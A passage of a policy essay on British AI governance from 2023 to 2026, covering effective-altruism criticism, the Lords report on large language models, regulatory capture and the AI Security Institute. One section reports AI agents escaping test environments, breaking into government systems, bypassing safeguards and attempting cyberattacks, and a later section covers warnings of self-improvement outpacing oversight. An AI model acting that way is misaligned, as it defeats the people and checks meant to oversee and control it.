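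The lack of a law fits the delay version better. Companies have sold increasingly powerful models in Britain since 2023 without new duties specific to them, and some may well be pleased. But the government's light touch came before its interest in extinction, and ministers have since given largely unrelated reasons for it. Evie Breese reported in openDemocracy (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026) that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans and might escape their control. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer, John Buyers, said this overstated the law. Owners may sue a developer that copies their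 material without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training.

Ministers have also said that they want an international agreement before a domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that they hoped to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure that agreement. This also delays legislation, but the reason is that other countries make the models.

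The expertise step has the strongest evidence, and most of it comes from the government. On the same BBC programme as Tallinn, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He did not want independent testing before release to be legally required. Constantin, citing the Guardian, says officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

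The government created the institute because it was worried about catastrophic risks. The institute needs early access to models, which companies can refuse, and officials now treat the possible loss of that access as a reason not to legislate. Companies have therefore gained some power over British policy through the body that tests their products. This could have happened without anyone planning it and without effective altruists being involved. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, disagrees with Reynolds and argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

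But fear of extinction is only part of the explanation. Reynolds was talking about the whole country's access to the models, which businesses and public services want for ordinary work. A government unconcerned about existential risk would still hesitate to upset the only suppliers of a technology it considered essential.

The nearest thing to a binding rule is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not become law by the end of November 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled the clause on 19 October to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and fill in the details later. Elle Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. In her reading,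 an AI developer could come under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model, and ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its systems and punish it for refusing. Smith worried that such powers would drive AI companies away, and made no complaint about capture by them.

### The charge that alarm holds back business

Smith accepted that AI risks were real and that the government had a part in reducing them. But Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so she thought it needed quick access to foreign models to compete and to defend itself against hackers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organisations that had lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the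 US. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the 7 per cent must be due to other rules or to commercial decisions. The higher figure for the EU, which does have an AI law, gives her argument some support, but the gap is fairly small and could have other causes.

Andrew Orlowski (2023) made a different complaint in the best-known British attack on alarmism that year, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in the libertarian-leaning online magazine Spiked. He wrote that politicians had fallen for science fiction while potholes spread and NHS waiting lists grew. "The weirdos have captured Westminster", he wrote, since the government's national AI strategy of 2021. He pointed out that the strategy had given existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, which he thought was about right.

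Orlowski blamed money from Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, and borrowed his account of the ideology from Gebru and Émile Torres. He barely mentioned lost investment or burdens on companies. His article is another version of the distraction claim, though he would have given the attention to roads and hospitals instead of biased algorithms. He also thought the danger was imaginary because the technology was poor, and quoted research in which ChatGPT answered most clinical questions incorrectly. The campaigners of 2023 could have used the same finding to argue for regulation, since a medical chatbot that gives wrong answers can hurt people.

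The most powerful critics of alarm about AI have been in Washington. In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the thinking behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". According to Herb Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), the administration argued that safety rules would make America fall behind China. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax".

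Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw this as an attempt to discredit a much wider public worry before it could turn into legislation. In a poll they cited, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and few of those people can have been effective altruists. British critics in 2023 sometimes took a similar approach, choosing the easier course of pointing out that the idea came from an odd movement in Oxford over explaining why it was wrong.

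The attacks matter to Britain mainly because its government depends on American companies for the models it tests and uses. Reynolds said the race to build AI was largely between the US and China, and that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. British comment on the American quarrel began before the administration joined in, with Ough's column appearing on 11 September, a few days before the Defense Department's post. The column discussed the suspicion that AI companies wanted regulation, whereas the administration complained that regulation would cripple them.

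These criticisms cannot all be right, because talk of extinction could not both prevent and produce binding rules in the same country at the same time. AI Now argues that such talk keeps effective rules away from AI companies. Musk thinks it will bring rules that suit the biggest companies, and the White House thinks it will bring rules that hold back the entire industry. Those two fears are partly compatible, since a licensing requirement could hurt the industry as a whole while protecting its largest firms. Britain has had a lot of talk about extinction and no binding law on frontier AI, which is what one would expect if AI Now were right, though the talk may not have caused this outcome.

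The criticism has also changed since 2023, when reporters at Politico and The Citizens asked whether effective altruists had too much influence over the government. In November 2026, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead. This is almost the reverse of the White House's complaint and much nearer to Miotti's. It is also harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea of AI risk, because Williams objects that the movement will not stop the companies.

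### The incidents of 2026 and the word "speculative"

The open letter before Bletchley complained of "speculation", and Clegg and many others used similar words about the risks on the agenda. In 2023 this was a fair description of most of the claims about AI systems escaping control, but it no longer fits all of them. According to the business committee, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of just answering questions) have since broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Breese lists reports of agents made by American laboratories carrying out or attempting cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.

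In November 2026, somebody attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Ministers appear to have taken the threat seriously. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported that Narayan then advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

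Human extinction is still a prediction, and none of these incidents came close to it. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a government website shows that its developer can temporarily lose control of it, but people who expect a future system to keep humans from ever regaining control still have to argue from trends. The taskforce was nevertheless right to start studying this sort of escape early, with ARC Evals in 2023, when critics considered the subject remote. Orlowski's view that the technology was too poor to be dangerous now looks plainly wrong.

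The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing catastrophe and dealing with harm that has already happened. Her examples of past harm include a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to fighting between countries. The Department for Work and Pensions pays benefits, so an attack on it threatens many of the people Amnesty was worried about when it criticised automated welfare decisions.

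The distraction claim is about how governments spend their time, so none of this refutes it. A real danger can take even more time from other work than an imaginary one, because ministers can't safely ignore it. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. His announcement did not mention how those departments use algorithms to decide people's claims.

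## How Parliament, ministers and the institute responded

Committees in both Houses of Parliament examined the government's change of direction while it was happening. Ministers are expected to answer select committee reports in writing, so these inquiries drew replies on matters that DSIT's press office had not addressed, such as conflicts of interest among the government's AI experts.

### The Lords report on large language models

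The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held the fullest of these inquiries and published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell, took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, including Ian Hogarth, and read more than 900 pages of written submissions.

The committee accepted much of the 2023 criticism, concluding that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It noted that ministers had promised £100 million for British AI capability in April 2023 and had set up an institute for safety research by November. In between, they had closed two advisory bodies, the AI Council and the data ethics board. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that ministers had wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. Dame Wendy Hall, a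 computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, saying that the work itself was still balanced, regardless of any change in rhetoric. The committee found some programmes that supported her view, including a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer. But the institute's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, nearly 90 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the government also funded other work on present harms, but it is hard to see as a sign of equal treatment.

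Critics welcomed the committee's recommendations less than its diagnosis. The committee mainly wanted ministers to go back to promoting growth, with more computing power, better skills and help for university spinouts. Its second priority was near-term risks, and those it considered most immediate were security threats: cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child abuse and disinformation. But it also warned that language models were "particularly prone to discrimination and bias", and asked the institute to find ways to detect and reduce such harms.

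The committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that might kill more than 1,000 people or cost more than £10 billion. It thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and was concerned that there were no agreed warning signs. It called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", saying such a risk was almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. UK Parliament's summary for the general public, *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, said more bluntly, "A robot apocalypse is not likely."

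The evidence the committee cited does not justify so much confidence about the next ten years. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models, saw no strong existential risk from them. Stuart Russell thought they were only "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence, but could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to find the rest. The committee also cited surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. Human-level AI would not necessarily pose an existential risk, and the committee may be right, but its witnesses disagreed more than its conclusion suggests.

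The committee thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve", and it wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. Although it considered fears of extinction overblown, it asked for tougher rules on the most powerful models than did the ministers who had organised a summit around those fears. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that attention to extreme risks always goes with leniency towards AI companies, or that scepticism about extinction means leaving the companies alone.

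Effective altruism comes up only in the footnotes to the committee's discussion of capture and conflicts of interest. One footnote cites Laurie Clarke's Politico article for the view that talk of catastrophe distracts from copyright, bias and reliability, and another cites it as an example of public interest in Hogarth. The committee's pages on catastrophic risk cite the effective altruist community's own work, including an overview by the Center for AI Safety, a study by ARC Evals and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a rumoured breakthrough at OpenAI. Like the officials who had set up the taskforce, the committee's staff evidently found that much of the available writing on these dangers came from a small field.

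### Regulatory capture and Hogarth's investments

Throughout its inquiry, the committee encountered "mounting concern about regulatory capture". It thought capture could result from lobbying by companies, or from officials who lacked technical knowledge relying on a few industry experts. It also raised the risk of groupthink, which it described as a dominant view that nobody systematically challenges, and referred to Parliament's work on the lessons of the Iraq war. This is the closest the report comes to the charge that the taskforce drew on one school of thought. However, the committee's concern was that groupthink would favour particular companies, and it did not accuse the taskforce of groupthink.

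Some witnesses had interests of their own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk, but it invests in start-ups that such a cartel would shut out. Neil Lawrence also saw "a very serious danger", and his warning is harder to attribute to self-interest because his Cambridge chair is named after DeepMind.

To guard against capture, the committee wanted DSIT to have outsiders challenge its proposals before ministers adopted them, measure how new rules affected competition, and publish draft technical standards for comment. It also called for more secondments, from civil society as well as industry and universities. Luke Kemp had seen secondments as one of the ways donors gain influence. The committee thought officials needed the help and should take it from a wider range of organisations, under stricter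 safeguards.

The committee used Hogarth to illustrate the problem of private interests. He and his investment platform had put money into businesses directly connected with his new job. The committee questioned him in public and DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, in private, and was reassured that the government took the matter seriously. It said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it criticised DSIT for setting no deadline for confirming that Hogarth had done what he had agreed to do, and for publishing too little about what that was. It wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

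### The government's answer to the Lords

In her reply of 17 April, Donelan (2024) promised to respond to each recommendation but then grouped them, sometimes more than a dozen at a time, which made it easy to leave out the awkward ones.

| What the committee recommended | How Donelan answered |
|---|---|
| Move away from a narrow view of AI safety | The government's approach already promoted both safety and innovation; it had invested over £3.5 billion in AI since 2014 |
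| New safeguards against capture and groupthink | No new safeguards; recruits to the institute's research unit must declare conflicts of interest |
| A public statement on conflicts within six months of a senior appointment | No direct answer |
| Ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers | Agreed that it needed a diverse range of skills; it would appoint more "sociotechnical experts" |
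| Competition as an explicit aim of AI policy | A bill before Parliament would give the competition regulator new powers |
| A published register of AI risks | Officials were running a register that covered bias as well as catastrophe; no promise to publish it |
| Published warning signs of catastrophe | An international scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, would help; no list promised |
| Compulsory tests for high-risk models | Binding measures would be needed eventually, but ministers would not "rush to regulate" |

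She conceded the most on expertise. She said the institute had hired 30 technical experts, with a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience, and had worked with ethicists and researchers who study society. But she named none of these partners and did not say how many of the 30 had a background outside computing. She also did not promise any change to the institute's advisers, which the committee had asked for.

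The conflict-of-interest rule is two sentences long. Everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, and DSIT would deal with them through a process that Munby had agreed. This is a sensible minimum, but Donelan did not say whether the rule also covered the chair, outside advisers or partner organisations, or whether a past research grant counted as a conflict. She did not offer to publish the declarations, so the rule gave the public no way to find out what Jade Leung, for example, had declared on arriving from OpenAI. Even complete declarations would not reveal groupthink, because people with no shares or grants can still all believe the same thing.

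Stowell (2024) made a similar point when she replied on 2 May. She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against capture, and said this "needs to go beyond declaring interests". She warned that even an unfounded impression that policymakers and technology leaders were too close could do lasting damage to public trust. She also noted that many of the programmes Donelan had listed as proof of balance dated from before the shift towards safety.

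Her letter also found more common ground in the formal response than in the government's first comment to the press, when it said it did "not accept" the committee's findings. She was harshest about copyright, writing that ministers had found about £400 million for the institute but had set up and then abandoned a series of roundtables on copyright.

A general election soon cut the correspondence short. The Communications and Digital Committee lists a further letter from Donelan dated 16 May, six days before Sunak called the election. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, when Lord Vallance, a Labour science minister, replied for the government, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

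### The Commons science committee

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee focused more on whether the government had enough power than on whether its concerns were balanced. Their interim report, in August 2023, listed twelve challenges of governing AI, with bias first and existential risk last. They urged ministers to announce an AI bill that November, but ministers kept to the white paper's plan of relying on existing regulators.

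The committee's final report came out in May 2024, after Sunak had called the election. MPs had heard suggestions that the institute could not get access to some companies' models to test them before release. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons for refusing. They also thought the £10 million ministers had set aside to prepare regulators for AI was far too little. Donelan had admitted to the Lords a month earlier that this money would not be a "fix all".

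Labour came to power that July promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeated the promise in vaguer terms, but no bill followed. Neither committee had secured the compulsory testing or legislation it wanted, and by 2026 access to models had become the institute's most obvious weakness.

### The institute's work on societal harm

The institute's stated remit included some of the critics' subjects from the beginning. DSIT's November 2023 overview gave it three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information. The tests were to cover dangerous capabilities, the security of the systems, loss of control, and effects on society. Under effects on society, officials listed biased outputs, discrimination, harm to privacy, and manipulation.

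However, this applied only to advanced AI. The institute might have tested a frontier model for bias if a council used a chatbot built on it to advise tenants, but it would have had no reason to look at a simple scoring formula that the same council used to decide whom to investigate for fraud, although the formula might have done more damage. Many of the systems that campaigners complained about in 2023 were simple ones like this.

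The institute then widened its work. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, had told the Lords committee that the institute would examine societal harms and bring in professional ethicists. By April 2024 Donelan was listing societal harm as one of three subjects for the first stage of testing, alongside misuse and loss of control. In May she announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which covers protecting the hospitals, banks, elections and other institutions that AI affects, as well as improving the models. The first round, that October, offered researchers up to £200,000 each. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had asked governments for something similar in *Science* in 2023.

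The grants were small next to the £100 million that ministers had allocated to the institute for its first two financial years. The published budget gives little idea of how much of the rest went on societal research, because it divides the £35.5 million for 2023–24 only into capital (about 87 per cent) and day-to-day spending. DSIT went from one frontier researcher in June 2023 to 30 technical experts ten months later, but it did not publish how many of them studied bias and how many studied bioweapons.

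The research itself is better evidence that the institute was doing more than looking for ways in which AI might end the world. In 2025 Chris Summerfield and colleagues at the institute and several universities reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. People can worry about that without believing in superintelligence, and the models were of a kind already in use. But political persuasion is a different problem from the unfair sackings and wrongful arrests that campaigners wanted investigated in 2023.

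### The change from "safety" to "security"

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those involving national security and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

He had a point, since the taskforce's first advisory board had three national-security officials and no ethicist. But the 2023 overview had listed bias among the things to test for, and ministers had now explicitly removed it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned. The previous government had promised that the AI Safety Institute would deal with a range of harms to people and society, and he could not tell whether ministers still had a plan for them.

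The timing also suggested that the government was considering how Washington would react. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the new Trump administration disliked both the word "safety" and efforts to correct bias in AI. Kyle said instead that the new name better described the work, and both explanations may be true. On the day of the renaming the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The agreement gave the government another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models the institute tested. Whatever the agreement's merits, this is the sort of closeness that Stowell had warned about.

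The new remit was a mixed result for the critics of 2023. They had complained about speculation, and much of the work that Kyle described dealt with crimes that already had victims, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also kept some of its research on society, including work in its 2025 research agenda on society's resilience to AI and on how AI systems influence their users. It seems to have kept subjects that ministers could describe as matters of security.

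Critics were largely right to fear that discrimination would be neglected. The open letter before the Bletchley summit had given the example of a lender that profiles people by postcode, which fitted poorly with both the earlier emphasis on frontier risk and the later one on security. In September 2023 officials privately told data ethics advisers that "safety" meant long-term frontier risks, and in February 2025 ministers publicly announced a comparable limit.

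But present harms lost priority to hacking, fraud and terrorism, rather than to the speculative risks that critics had mostly expected. The police and the intelligence agencies would have wanted to pursue those crimes even if effective altruism had never existed. There was also a case for leaving bias to other bodies. Britain has an equality regulator and a data protection regulator, and Donelan had described another DSIT unit, the successor to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as the government's lead on trustworthy AI. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if the other bodies have the staff and powers to do it, but the Commons science committee had already found that the regulators were underfunded.

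### A second taskforce

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and began by emphasising the benefits of AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that Lord Vallance would chair a new AI Taskforce to transform public services and increase growth. Vallance, who had replied for the government in the Lords debate, would report directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would lead the taskforce and attend Cabinet.

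The new taskforce has much in common with the first one as ministers conceived it in April 2023, before Hogarth arrived. Both were meant to spread AI through public services and took the Covid vaccine taskforce as their model. In the announcement, Burnham, Vallance and Narayan all talked about opportunity. Narayan also wanted to "secure our country", but none of them mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI.

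The institute stayed separate and moved to the same part of government. This put the people who test AI models closer to the prime minister, but also close to a body whose job is to get departments to use more AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that the taskforce was about to introduce in hospitals, both would take the problem to the same office. That might get the fault fixed quickly, or put the institute under pressure to play it down.

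### Access that depends on goodwill

By the autumn, people who wrote about the institute were mostly concerned with how little it could require of companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. They wrote that in September the White House asked the leading laboratories to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

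The campaigners of 2023 had feared that companies would cooperate with government testers only while it suited them. The September episode showed that a foreign government could also interrupt the tests, even when the companies were willing to cooperate. A British law might not have prevented this, because an American company given contradictory instructions by London and Washington would probably have followed Washington's and, if necessary, delayed its British release.

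Cavanaugh and Camilleri otherwise praised the institute, calling it "highly effective" and crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They wanted it to rely less on early access, and to do more to support British companies that test AI and to research ways of verifying what AI developers are doing. They also praised the "organic ecosystem" around the institute and the Bletchley summit, giving the Centre for the Governance of AI as an example. A reporter in 2023 might have introduced the centre by naming its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, but their 2026 article presented it as an economic asset, next to figures for jobs and output.

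Taylor's article *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Writing in *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor described the institute as "treading a delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while calls for regulation grew louder.

### The directors' letter to Burnham

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They did not know how far this would go, but said it might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than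 the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and No 10 published the letter that afternoon. The Straits Times reported the claim that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months" and attributed it to the institute. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says those words himself after he finishes reading the passage. The sentences quoted from the directors are more cautious than the coverage suggested.

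The letter put loss of control, the most contested of the taskforce's subjects in 2023, at the centre of government policy. A sceptic could say this was the circular process critics had described, because a body set up to look for a danger had now reported one. The objection has some merit, but the institute was free to report that the danger was receding. Its directors also repeatedly admitted uncertainty, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to alarm the prime minister into increasing their budget.

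A better objection is that ministers relied on the AI companies for information. Outsiders can test a finished model, but it is mainly the company that knows how it uses AI inside its own laboratories. Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with his principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, and that "even they are becoming worried". Sunak had also relied on the developers' warnings in 2023.

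Burnham's only evidence from outside the AI companies was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is a good reason to worry about criminals using AI, but it has little bearing on whether AI will soon improve itself without human help.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he wanted to call the Manchester Compact: humans should be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. This would partly meet Byrne's complaint,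 but Burnham was asking companies to cooperate and announced no new legal powers for the institute.

He also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". The institute's importance is no longer a partisan issue, but a Labour prime minister's praise for it in 2026 does not show whether Sunak's government consulted fairly in 2023.

### Effective altruism in the criticism of 2026

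Effective altruism plays little part in these British arguments about the institute. Byrne pressed Burnham about the conduct of the laboratories, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri worried about access and American pressure. The movement still comes up in British journalism. Tom Ough's UnHerd column in September mentioned the stakes that two of the movement's best-known donors hold in Anthropic, but the column was about the quarrel over AI companies rather than the institute's staffing.

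One likely reason for the change is that an unusual philosophy is no longer needed to explain alarm about advanced AI. In 2023 a reporter could reasonably wonder why a British prime minister was suddenly talking about extinction, and could point to the grants and secondments as an explanation. By November 2026 a government department had been attacked, apparently with the help of AI, and the heads of AI companies were asking for the technology to slow down. The institute had also become an established part of the civil service, with its own record to criticise. The older complaint could easily return, because Donelan's reply to the Lords committee included none of its recommended safeguards against groupthink and no promise to publish the declarations of interest required of the institute's recruits.
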